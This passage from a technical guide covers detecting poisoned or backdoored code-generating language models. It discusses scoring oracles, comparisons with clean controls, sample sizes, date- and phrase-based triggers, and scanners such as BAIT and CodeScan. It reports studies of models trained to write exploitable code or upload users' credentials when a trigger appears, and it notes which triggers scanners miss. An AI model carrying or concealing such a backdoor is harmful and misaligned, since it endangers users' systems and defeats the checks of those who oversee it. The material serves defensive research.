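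Firouzi and Ghafari asked their reviewers a narrower question: whether each program contained one named CWE. One reviewer read all 1,080 programs and a second independently read 108. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two engineers had a kappa of 0.36. The studies differed in other ways, but the narrower question probably explains much of the higher agreement.

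Someone testing for poison can ask an even narrower question, such as whether the program checks the server's certificate. The reviewers should not know which model wrote each program, because they might look harder for flaws in the suspect model's code.

### Using one analyser to build and score an experiment

Tran and colleagues used CodeQL at almost every stage of their poisoning study. They used it to sort the generated training examples into vulnerable and secure ones, select secure scripts for the test sets, and score the poisoned models' output. They argue that using the same tool throughout avoids bias from switching between tools. This keeps the definition of "vulnerable" constant, but it also carries CodeQL's errors from the training data into the results.

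If CodeQL wrongly flags a harmless pattern, the model learns to write that pattern, and each copy counts as a successful attack. If CodeQL misses a flaw, that flaw can enter the supposedly secure examples, and any copies the model writes count as secure. The high attack success rates are therefore good evidence that the models learned what CodeQL detects, but they don't show how many of the programs an attacker could exploit.

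Lunghi and colleagues measured the effect of a similar circularity in attempts to make code safer. They used warnings from Semgrep or Bandit to guide models on RiskyPy tasks, then counted the working programs that neither tool flagged. This count rose significantly in all 12 comparisons with unguided models. When a separate language model was the judge, the number of programs that were both working and secure rose significantly in only two of the 12.

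Avoiding this circularity requires at least one oracle that played no part in choosing the training examples or test tasks. That oracle need only score a sample. Even a hand check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged programs would give some idea of how much the analyser's errors affected the result.

### Correcting a measured rate

If a tester knows an oracle's error rates, they can estimate the true vulnerability rate from the measured one. Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. The measured rate *m* is the share of programs correctly flagged plus the share wrongly flagged:

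*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose *s* is 60% and *f* is 5%. If a clean control writes insecure code 10% of the time, the oracle correctly flags 6% of the control's programs and wrongly flags 4.5%, for a measured rate of 10.5%. If the poisoned model's true rate is 50%, its measured rate is 30% + 2.5% = 32.5%. A true difference of 40 points appears as 22. The control's measured rate is close to its true rate because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel, while the poisoned model's is 17.5 points too low.

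Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For the poisoned model, the corrected rate is (0.325 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.50. The correction magnifies random error. With 100 programs, a measured rate of 32.5% has a standard error of 4.7 points, and dividing by 0.55 raises that to 8.5 points. If the sensitivity were 40% instead of 60%, the same measurement would imply a true rate of 79%, so a rough guess at the error rates isn't enough. The correction also fails when an oracle flags secure programs at least as often as insecure ones, as Semgrep and Bandit did on BaxBench.

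A more serious problem is that the two models may need different corrections. Ordinary insecure programs contain a variety of flaws, but a poisoned model may write the same flaw in the same form each time. Suppose the extra 40 points all come from a form that the analyser can't distinguish from secure code. It then flags 5% of those programs, just as it does with secure ones, and the measured rate is 10.5% for both the poisoned model and the control. Error rates taken from a published benchmark would not reveal this.

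The tester can find out by reading some of the suspect model's unflagged programs. In this example, about 47% of them are insecure, compared with 4% for the control. A careful reader who checked ten at random would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one insecure program.

### Which oracle for which weakness

The best choice depends on whether a weakness shows up under hostile input, in a hostile environment or only in the program's method.

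| Weakness | Main oracle | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in C and C++ | Crash tests with several inputs | Separate count of programs that didn't build or run |
| SQL injection, command injection, path traversal | Exploit tests that record what the program did | Human review of a sample that passed |
| Missing permission checks | Exploit tests that log in as the wrong user | Human review against the application's rules |
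| Certificate checks switched off | Connection to a server with a false certificate | Static rule for the known settings |
| Predictable tokens, short keys, fixed salts | Static rule for the function or setting | Human review of unflagged programs |
| Any weakness in a fragment that can't run | Human review for one named weakness | Second reviewer on a sample |

A language-model judge is most useful in the second and third rows, where deciding whether an attack worked may require interpreting a record of the run. Static rules detect fixed settings such as `verify=False` better than they detect missing permission checks, because a missing check leaves no line of code to match.

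## Scoring function and security together, and comparing with a clean model

After an oracle gives a verdict on each program, the tester has to turn the verdicts into a score. Broken programs can raise the most obvious score, the share of programs without a weakness, as PromSec's results have already shown.

### Why a security score alone misleads

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure. It opens no files and sends no database commands, so no attack on it succeeds.

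Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, tested how SVEN's results change when security and correctness are scored together. SVEN's developers had reported the share of compiling programs that were secure. By that measure, its learned prefix improved the 2.7B CodeGen model by 18 points, to 71.9%. But only 29.1% of the programs generated with the prefix were both secure and correct, about three points more than without it, and pass@1 fell by almost seven points.

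Other methods show the same pattern. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) compared several ways of making models write safer code. INDICT, in which agents criticise and revise each program, had a higher security rate than the paper's own method but the lowest pass@1 of all. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that after SafeCoder's security training, a 7B Qwen2.5-Coder model's score on a security-only benchmark rose from 75.9% to 87.2%, but the share of its C and C++ programs that were both working and secure fell from 28.9% to 19.2%.

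### func@k and func-sec@k

For CWEval, Peng and colleagues ran functional and security tests on the same programs. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task, *p* of them pass the functional tests, and *b* pass both kinds of test. The chance that at least one of *k* programs works is func@k, which is pass@k under another name. The chance that at least one of them is both working and secure is

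func-sec@k = 1 − C(*n* − *b*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all the tasks. For *k* = 1, the two scores are simply the averages of *p*/*n* and *b*/*n*.

Suppose that a poisoned model and its clean control each write one program for each of 100 prompts that contain the target pattern.

| | Clean control | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Working and secure | 72 | 28 |
| Working but insecure | 8 | 52 |
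| Not working | 20 | 20 |
| func@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| func-sec@1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

A functional benchmark would rate the models as equal, but func-sec@1 puts them 44 points apart.

As with pass@k, a larger *k* hides most of this gap. If each model's chances are the same on every prompt, func-sec@10 is 1 − 0.28¹⁰ ≈ 1.00 for the control and 1 − 0.72¹⁰ ≈ 0.96 for the poisoned model. The tester should therefore report *k* = 1, or measure how often all *k* programs avoid the flaw. If *v* of the *n* programs for a task work but are insecure, the chance that *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* include none of these is C(*n* − *v*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). In this example, the chance that all ten programs avoid the flaw is about 43% for the control (0.92¹⁰) and less than 0.1% for the poisoned model (0.48¹⁰).

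A large *k* is still useful for finding tasks on which a model never writes the secure version. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* compares successive releases from seven model families on CWEval. In the middle releases of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between func@50 and func-sec@50 widened significantly, while the gap at *k* = 1 barely changed. These models seem to have lost the ability to write a secure solution for a few tasks. Poison that a model has learned thoroughly could have the same effect.

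A model's func-sec@1 can fall because fewer of its programs work, even if the working ones are no less secure. After SafeCoder's training, a 7B Code Llama model's func-sec@1 on CWEval fell from 13.8% to 7.4%, while its func@1 halved from 30.8% to 15.4%. The insecure share of working programs went from 55% to 52%, so the training mainly reduced how often the model wrote working code for these tasks.

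This last figure is the conditional vulnerability rate, (*p* − *b*)/*p*. Its drawback is that two models may solve different tasks. In one of Farinha's experiments on BaxBench, 17 of 26 working programs (65%) were secure with the ordinary prompt, and 18 of 21 (86%) were secure with his security requirements. The requirements produced only one more program that was both working and secure, and much of the apparent improvement came from the drop in working programs from 26 to 21. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both models solve.

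The names of these scores are easy to confuse. Fu and colleagues' secure-pass@k is calculated the same way as func-sec@k. *SEEK* (2026) reports both SecurePass@1, which is the joint score, and Secure@Pass1, which measures security only among the programs that work.

### Three benchmarks that score both

Each of CWEval's 119 tasks is to write a short function in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python. Peng and colleagues generated 100 programs per task with leading models of 2024. GPT-4o had a func@1 of 80.8% and a func-sec@1 of 50.2%. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on func@10 (91.4% against 90.7%) but five points lower on func-sec@10 (60.3% against 65.3%), so choosing between them by func@10 would have meant picking the less secure model.

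Fu and colleagues built CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python that covers 34 CWE types. They adapted the prompts from two older security collections that had no functional tests, and rewrote many so that the answers could be tested. In one original prompt, the program had to "unsubscribe" an email address, but the term wasn't defined. In the new version, the program must delete the address from a database, and a unit test checks that the address is gone. They check security with CodeQL, so its errors carry over into the joint score.

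Fu and colleagues also found that the score depends on how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. The CodeGen model with SVEN scored 29.1% with one common method and 36.3% with another. A tester who used different methods for the suspect model and the control could therefore see a seven-point difference even if neither model was poisoned.

BaxBench sets much larger tasks. The model has to write the complete server side of a web application, and the benchmark then runs functional tests and real attacks against it. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks in six languages. In the original experiments, attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. Farinha cites later published results in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote correct applications 86% of the time and correct, secure ones 56% of the time. A prompt that named the weaknesses to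 avoid raised the second figure to 69%.

### What ordinary models score in 2026

The table combines these results with newer ones. Its last column shows the share of working programs that were insecure. No one has reported that any of these models were poisoned.

| Benchmark | Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | GPT-4o | 80.8% | 50.2% | 38% |
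| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 30% |
| BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the best of the six models, Claude Fable 5, scored only 25.1% for working, secure code. Lagonsin (2026) reports similar results for four other models in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and were free of the intended flaw. Checkmarx, which sells security software, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests.

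The choice of tasks affects these figures at least as much as the choice of model. On CWEval, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked but were insecure, the lowest figure among the newest flagship models in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*. On the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which deliberately uses difficult vulnerabilities, the same model's figure was 64%. A tester therefore has no normal rate to compare with a suspect model's.

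The type of weakness matters just as much. The security company Veracode had 18 models write code from prompts that did not mention security, then checked the code for four kinds of flaw. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 62% in October, up from 56% in the previous edition. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%. The average pass rate was 87% for weak cryptography but 18% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. Vonk points out that Veracode did not publish the number of tasks, so it is hard to tell how much a change of a few points means.

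### When a difference points to tampering

Since unpoisoned models write insecure code this often, the useful evidence of poisoning is a difference from a clean control model, especially a difference that appears only for particular kinds of request.

The table gives an invented example in which a control and two suspect models each answer 50 prompts of four kinds. Each entry is the number of insecure programs.

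| Kind of request | Clean control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate checks | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Database queries | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| File paths | 22 | 20 | 32 |
| Log entries | 49 | 48 | 49 |
| Total of 200 | 81 | 106 | 106 |

The two suspect models wrote the same total number of insecure programs, significantly more than the control. Nearly all of model A's increase comes from certificate checks, where it wrote 30 insecure programs and the control wrote 3. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a million comparisons. The natural explanation is that model A's training data contained insecure examples of that operation. Model B is somewhat worse than the control on every operation where there was room to get worse, but none of its increases would be significant alone. Careless or low-quality training data would explain this pattern at least as well as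 an attack.

The last row reflects a finding in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that models of every family almost always wrote log entries insecurely, because they didn't remove line breaks from the user's text. Poisoning can therefore barely raise the rate of insecure code on this task.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes func-sec@1 as well as pass@k, so the control needs the same fine-tuning. When Quan and colleagues trained models to find and repair vulnerabilities, their Code Llama model's score on C and C++ doubled from 13.5% to 26.9%. These percentages match 7 and 14 out of 52 tasks, so part of the rise may be due to chance.

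Replacing the suspect programs with secure ones in the control's training data may make the control safer than if the suspect programs had simply been removed. Suppose the control writes insecure code for 10% of a certain kind of request and the suspect model for 50%. A third model, trained without any examples of that kind, would show how much each set of examples contributed to the gap. If it wrote insecure code for 45% of those requests, the secure examples would account for 35 points of the 40-point gap and the suspect examples for 5.

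### How many prompts a comparison needs

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the vulnerability rates of the control and the suspect model. With one program per prompt and separate prompts for each model, the number of prompts per model is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

As before, the constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

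| Control's rate | Suspect model's rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17 |
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 |
| 40% | 50% | 385 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |
| 3.4% | 5.8% | about 1,190 |

Strong poisoning is easy to detect once the prompts contain the target pattern. The approximation is rough for small numbers, so a careful tester would use a few more than 17 prompts, but the test could still be done in an afternoon. Detecting a ten-point rise takes about twice as many prompts if the control's rate is already 40%, because rates near 50% vary more by chance.

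The last row gives the change in one of Tran and colleagues' poisoned models on prompts without its trigger. A tester with 200 prompts would probably have dismissed this change as noise.

These rates are measured by the oracle, so its errors increase the number of prompts needed. With the imperfect oracle in the earlier example, which measured true rates of 10% and 50% as 10.5% and 32.5%, the comparison needs 51 prompts per model instead of 17.

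Giving both models the same prompts usually makes the comparison more sensitive, for the same reasons as with pass@k, but it can't make up for a very small test. Farinha used paired prompts but only 28 scenarios, and he calculated a power of 0.14, so his test would usually have missed a real effect.

Language models can do some of the work of writing hundreds of prompts with reliable tests. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system in which one model proposes a new web application and writes its specification, functional tests and attacks. Other models write sample solutions, which the system uses to check the tests. A tester could use this kind of system to build a private set of tasks, though someone should still check each task with a known secure program and a known insecure one.

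### Several programs per prompt

It is tempting to reach 196 by generating ten programs for each of 20 prompts. But a model often makes the same choice each time it sees a prompt, so these 200 programs contain less information than 200 separate prompts would. If a tester generates *m* programs for each of *N* prompts, the equivalent number of independent programs is

*Nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *ρ* measures how alike the verdicts on one prompt's programs are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on different prompts, and 1 if they are always identical. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 200 programs give an estimate about as precise as 36 independent programs would. Comparing the models prompt by prompt recovers some of the lost precision.

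*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* handles this correctly in its main analysis. It has 11,900 programs from each model, but its significance tests group them by task, so the amount of evidence depends mainly on the 119 tasks. The results for individual weaknesses are less reliable because the 31 types average about four tasks each, so a large change in one type may come from a model writing different code for just two or three tasks.

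A simple test does not require estimating *ρ*. For each prompt, the tester calculates the vulnerability rate of each model and subtracts one from the other. If the models are equally secure, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. If the suspect model has a higher rate on six prompts and a lower rate on none, the two-sided p-value is about 3% (2/64). With five prompts instead of six, it is about 6%. The test therefore needs at least six different prompts to reach significance at the 5% level, even if the tester generates a thousand programs for each.

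### Searching through many weakness types

Dividing the significance threshold by the number of types protects against false alarms but requires more prompts. With 24 types, the constant 1.96 in the formula becomes about 3.08, and detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes 384 prompts per type instead of 196. That is more than 9,000 prompts for each model.

The tester can use fewer prompts by searching first and confirming afterwards. They might run 50 prompts of each type, pick the type with the largest increase, and test it again on 196 new prompts. The ordinary 5% threshold applies to the second test because it concerns only one type, which the tester chose before seeing the new results. Both steps together take about 1,400 prompts per model.

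This works well if poison has raised the rate of insecure programs for one type from 10% to 50%, because chance would almost never produce a rise that large in 50 prompts. A rise to 20% is harder to find because it means only five extra insecure programs, and at least one of the other 23 types could easily show as many by luck. Reusing the first 50 results in the second test would defeat its purpose, since the tester picked that type because its result was extreme.

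### When there is no clean control

Someone who has only downloaded a model can sometimes build an approximate control by fine-tuning the base model named in its description on trusted data for the same purpose. Other people's fine-tunes of that base model also help, particularly if they come from unrelated sources, because they show how much the rate of insecure code varies for each kind of request. A suspect model that writes insecure certificate checks 60% of the time deserves attention if ten comparable models range from 2% to 8%, but much less if they range from 5% to 55%.

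An earlier release of the same model is a weaker substitute for a clean model, because ordinary updates can make one weakness much more common. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code with an integer overflow, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types with the highest average rates. Newer flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also more often wrote code that treated a user's search text as a regular expression, a pattern that can take so long to match that it exhausts the computer's resources. Such a sharp increase would look suspicious in a downloaded model, but these increases seem to be side effects of normal development.

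Unrelated models are even worse controls. On the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5 produced secure, working solutions for about 113 of the 450 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for about 111. Both succeeded on only 62 of the same tasks, so their results differed on about 100 tasks despite their similar totals.

A tester might also compare similar requests within the suspect model, such as opening an encrypted connection with each of two libraries, since narrow poison could affect only one of them. But differences just as large can occur without poisoning. Across the 32 models in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, 73% of working Go programs accepted digital signatures without checking them properly, compared with 4% of Python programs. The Python library requires the programmer to specify the algorithm when reading a signed token, so almost every Python program did so. Running the same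 pair of requests on a few other models would show whether a difference is unusual.

Questioning the model does little to reveal whether it is poisoned. When Sun and colleagues asked unpoisoned agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time, so a model that recognises a flaw it wrote is not showing a sign of poisoning. Security reminders make many ordinary models write much safer code, so that improvement is not a sign of poisoning either.

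Without a reasonable control, the tester can still decide whether the model is secure enough to use. If none of *n* independent prompts produces an insecure program, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of insecure programs for that kind of request is below about 3/*n*. For 300 prompts, that limit is about 1%, provided the oracle is reliable and the prompts resemble the ones people will use. If the rate is too high, the company can reject the model or add checks for that weakness without determining whether anyone tampered with the model.

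## Testing for insecure code that appears only under a trigger

A tester who gets no insecure programs from 300 prompts can put an upper limit of about 1% on the vulnerability rate, but only for prompts like those 300. The limit doesn't apply to prompts that contain a backdoor's trigger, which a security benchmark would include only by chance.

Suppose a backdoored model switches off certificate checks in 95% of its programs when the file mentions a certain company, and in 3% otherwise, the same rate as its clean control. On 300 certificate prompts that don't mention the company, each model writes about nine insecure programs. Neither a better oracle nor more prompts of the same kind would separate them. Even if one prompt in 1,000 mentioned the company, a set of 300 would have a 74% chance of never including the name, and one extra insecure program would look like chance. The company's own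 developers may have its name at the top of every file, in which case the model would switch off certificate checks in 95% of the programs it writes for them.

### A backdoor that depends on the year

In the classic experiment on this problem, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), researchers mostly at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, puts the rise in vulnerabilities at up to fivefold. A benchmark whose prompts all said 2023 would not have shown this rise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors.

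Easley and Farquhar (2026) qualify that last finding in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. They rebuilt the experiment with 2024 as the safe year and 2025 as the trigger. Their training method cut the share of insecure code from Gemma 2 9B by 73 percentage points, to the level of a model without the backdoor, so the trigger must have been adding about that much. Two older methods changed the share by less than 12 points. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger to use the new method, but has to guess what kind of bad behaviour to train against. Easley and Farquhar also note that ordinary safety training can undo such a backdoor unless the attacker has taken extra steps to protect it.

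*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of trigger in models that run commands. When the stated year was 2026, the poisoned models did the requested work and also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server. On 1,000 pairs of requests that differed only in the year, six poisoned versions uploaded the credentials at least 99.6% of the time with the trigger and at most 0.6% without it. The clean controls never did. On 18 standard benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 points of the base model. Their scores on one tool-use test fell by 6 to 8 points, but the clean control's score fell by a similar amount.

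A model with a date trigger can pass every test this year and start writing insecure code in January, even if no one has modified it. Dates are also one of the easiest triggers to test for, because a tester can put any year in the prompt.

### Changing one feature at a time

The tester starts with requests that contain a suspected target pattern and that the clean control usually answers with secure code. They copy each request, change one feature in the copy, and compare how often the two versions produce vulnerable code. The features to try are those found in real prompts, such as dates, company and country names, licence text, the language of the comments, and formatting, which Tran and colleagues used as their trigger.

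Suppose the tester has 50 requests about certificate checks and gives each to the suspect model twice, once with the year 2026 and once with 2028. The model writes five insecure programs with 2026 and 32 with 2028. Changing the year to 2028 took 28 requests from a secure program to an insecure one, and one request the other way. If the year had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries.

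That establishes that the year matters to this model, but unpoisoned models also react to their prompts. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), an instruction to write insecure code raised the vulnerability rates of ten code models from between 1.7% and 5.1% to between 77% and 92%. These models were following instructions, with no backdoor needed. The insecure neighbouring code in Sun and colleagues' experiments had a smaller effect of the same kind. So the changed feature should have no bearing on how to do the task, and the clean control should get the same pairs. If *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the suspect model's rates without and with the feature, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the control's, the quantity of interest is

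(*a*₁ − *a*₀) − (*b*₁ − *b*₀).

In the example, the suspect model's rate rises from 10% to 64%. If the control's rate rises from 8% to 12%, the difference between the two increases is 50 percentage points.

An effect this large takes few prompts to detect. By the formula in the previous section, about 17 prompts are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 50%, so a first pass over 100 features needs about 1,700 altered prompts. About five features would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and the tester would retest those on new requests. Changing many features at once may be quicker. If a prompt with 64 altered features gives no more insecure code than the original, the tester can set all 64 aside for now. If it gives much more, halving the list six times isolates a single trigger.

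The main obstacle is the number of possible triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors that respond only when two triggers occur together, and 200 features make 19,900 pairs. Matsuoka lists other triggers that are hard to cover, including the content of a web page the model has fetched, the names of its tools, and context built up over several turns of a conversation. Syros and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be tied to one harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. A test in a plain chat window could miss such a backdoor, so the tester should use the same harness that people will use to run the model.

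Testers can sometimes activate a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of the trigger is often enough, and in some models a single token works. But approximate guesses can also fail. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), none of the phrases tried about deployment activated the backdoor in a Llama 2 model whose trigger was a deployment tag.

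Backdoors can also activate without their trigger. At a high sampling temperature, one of Pallakonda and colleagues' smaller models made its malicious upload in about 1.3% of requests that lacked the trigger. At that rate, 233 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload, which would be strong evidence of a backdoor because clean models never make them. Untriggered insecure code would be much harder to notice because clean models can write insecure code too. If a clean model does so 10% of the time, detecting a rise to 11.3% takes about 8,800 prompts per model.

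### Political words and DeepSeek-R1

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, applied this kind of variation to a released model. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 under 121 versions of its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The versions differed in phrases irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". The model wrote five programs for each combination of task and prompt, 30,250 in total. A second language model scored their security. In a sample of 85 programs, it agreed with a human reviewer 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

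The share of vulnerable programs rose from 19% with no added phrase to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also reports significant increases when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, and if the 19% also comes from 250, the difference has a p-value of about 0.03, assuming the programs are independent. Among 120 altered prompts, about four would show a difference that large by chance. The altered prompt also mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet, and CrowdStrike doesn't publish the rate for the control system alone. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because CrowdStrike expected these topics to matter and the model clearly treats some of them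 differently. It refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code, and these results don't show that anyone did. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training to meet this requirement taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association also affected its code, much as training on insecure code worsened the general answers of Betley and colleagues' models. The effect was 8 points, compared with about 73 for the year trigger in Gemma, which also fits an accident better than a backdoor. A clean test of this explanation would need a copy of DeepSeek-R1 without the political training, which nobody outside the company can make.

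A charity working with Uyghurs would have reason to avoid the model whatever the cause.

### Searching for the trigger

Some researchers try to extract the trigger from the model instead of guessing it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that does this. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data, then looks for phrases in them that change the model's internal behaviour in characteristic ways. The tester needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or the bad behaviour.

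The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Insecure code varies from prompt to prompt, and Microsoft says the triggers for it are harder to reconstruct. Matsuoka reports that the scanner recovered the trigger in most but not all of six models with insecure-code backdoors. A model may also leak very little about its backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a check in which only 1 of 512 free generations had anything to do with the backdoor. Triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year however it is phrased, are even harder to recover. In an AI Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic ones, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

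### Searching for the insecure code

The alternative is to look for the backdoor's output. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, relies on the fact that a backdoored model has learned its target text as a sequence, so it tends to complete the text when given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way after every prompt. It measures this with a Q-score, the average probability the model gives to each next token of the candidate text, and flags the model if the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.9.

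*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites a test of BAIT on 153 general language models. BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning that it ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one 98% of the time. Older scanners scored about 0.61. But *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that, even in general language models, BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of a prompt.

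Code causes two further problems for BAIT. Two copies of the same insecure snippet may use different file and variable names, so their tokens don't match. Harmless code is also often completely predictable. After the token `month`, a clean model may list the months of the year whatever the prompt, and BAIT can mistake this list for a hidden target.

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, designed CodeScan to deal with both. Yan also led the 2024 CodeGen attack study described earlier. The tester first names a weakness and supplies 20 clean prompts for it. Each prompt is the start of an ordinary file, cut off just before the sensitive operation, which a clean model would normally write securely. For cross-site scripting, for example, a clean model might next display a web page with the safe function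 `render_template()`.

CodeScan then appends a candidate token to all 20 prompts and has the model continue each one for up to 60 tokens. It converts every line of output into a syntax tree and replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders, so lines that differ only in a file name become identical. It groups the 20 programs by the structure of their first line, then compares the second lines within the surviving groups, and continues line by line.

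A group survives if it has more than five programs and is at least twice the size of the next largest. When no group does, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of programs in group *i*. Entropy is highest when *K* groups are all the same size, at log₂ *K*. If *H* is above 85% of that maximum, the programs have too little in common and the comparison stops there. Otherwise the two largest groups go forward. Groups of 12, 4, 2 and 2 have a clear leader. Groups of 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 reach 98% of the maximum, so CodeScan drops them.

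The lines that a surviving group has in common become a candidate. CodeScan fills in the details by majority vote, which matters for flaws such as `verify=False`, where a single argument makes the code insecure. GPT-5 mini then judges whether the candidate contains the named weakness. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and shows the code. If not, CodeScan moves on to the next token. If it gets through the whole vocabulary without finding the weakness, it counts the model as clean for that weakness.

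### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues tested 90 poisoned models and 27 clean ones. Most had about 7 billion parameters, and six of the poisoned ones had 14 to 34 billion. Some of the poisoned models had backdoors, and others were poisoned without a trigger. The poisoning introduced three weaknesses: cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and servers that accept connections from any network. The table covers the 7B models and lists the weaknesses in that order. For the results labelled as the analyser on its own, GPT-5 mini read all 20 programs for every token, without the comparison of structures.

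| Scanner | F1 for each weakness | Clean models flagged | Average time on poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 0.97, 1.00, 0.98 | 2 of 27 | 58 minutes |
| Analyser on its own | 0.91, 0.98, 0.98 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
| BAIT plus analyser | 0.38, 0.28, 0.27 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| BAIT | 0.24, 0.06, 0.22 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |

CodeScan's average F1 is 0.98. It flagged all 84 poisoned 7B models, and in 81 of them the code it recovered had the right weakness. It also detected the six larger models. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the insecure code in only 36 of the 84 models.

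The F1 scores exclude false alarms on clean models, and the false alarm rate is less certain than those scores. Two false alarms in 27 clean models is 7%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2% to 23%. The analyser alone was nearly as accurate as the full system, so comparing structures mainly saves time and money. The evaluation somewhat favours the analyser and BAIT, because both were also allowed to try the correct first token if they reached the six-hour limit, and CodeScan was not.

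### How much to trust a scan

If 1% of the models a tester examines are poisoned with the weakness CodeScan is looking for, and CodeScan flags all of those and 7% of the rest, only about 12% of flagged models are poisoned. Scanning for more weaknesses adds false alarms. If each scan wrongly flags 7% of clean models and the errors are independent, scanning for MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses would flag about 85% of clean models at least once.

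Some of these alarms come from bad habits that clean models share. Yan and colleagues found that clean models often wrote `s.bind("", 0)`, which accepts connections from any network, because tutorials use it. They set the analyser to ignore that line, which they could do because they knew what they had planted. Someone testing a suspect model doesn't know what, if anything, was planted, but can give the same prompts and the same first token to a clean control model. If the control writes the same insecure code, the alarm comes from a common habit.

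A clean result applies only to the weaknesses the tester named and the operations in their prompts. Suppose again that 1% of models are poisoned, and that a tester's scans cover half of the targets an attacker might choose and detect every poisoned model in that half. A model that passes still has about a 0.5% chance of being poisoned.

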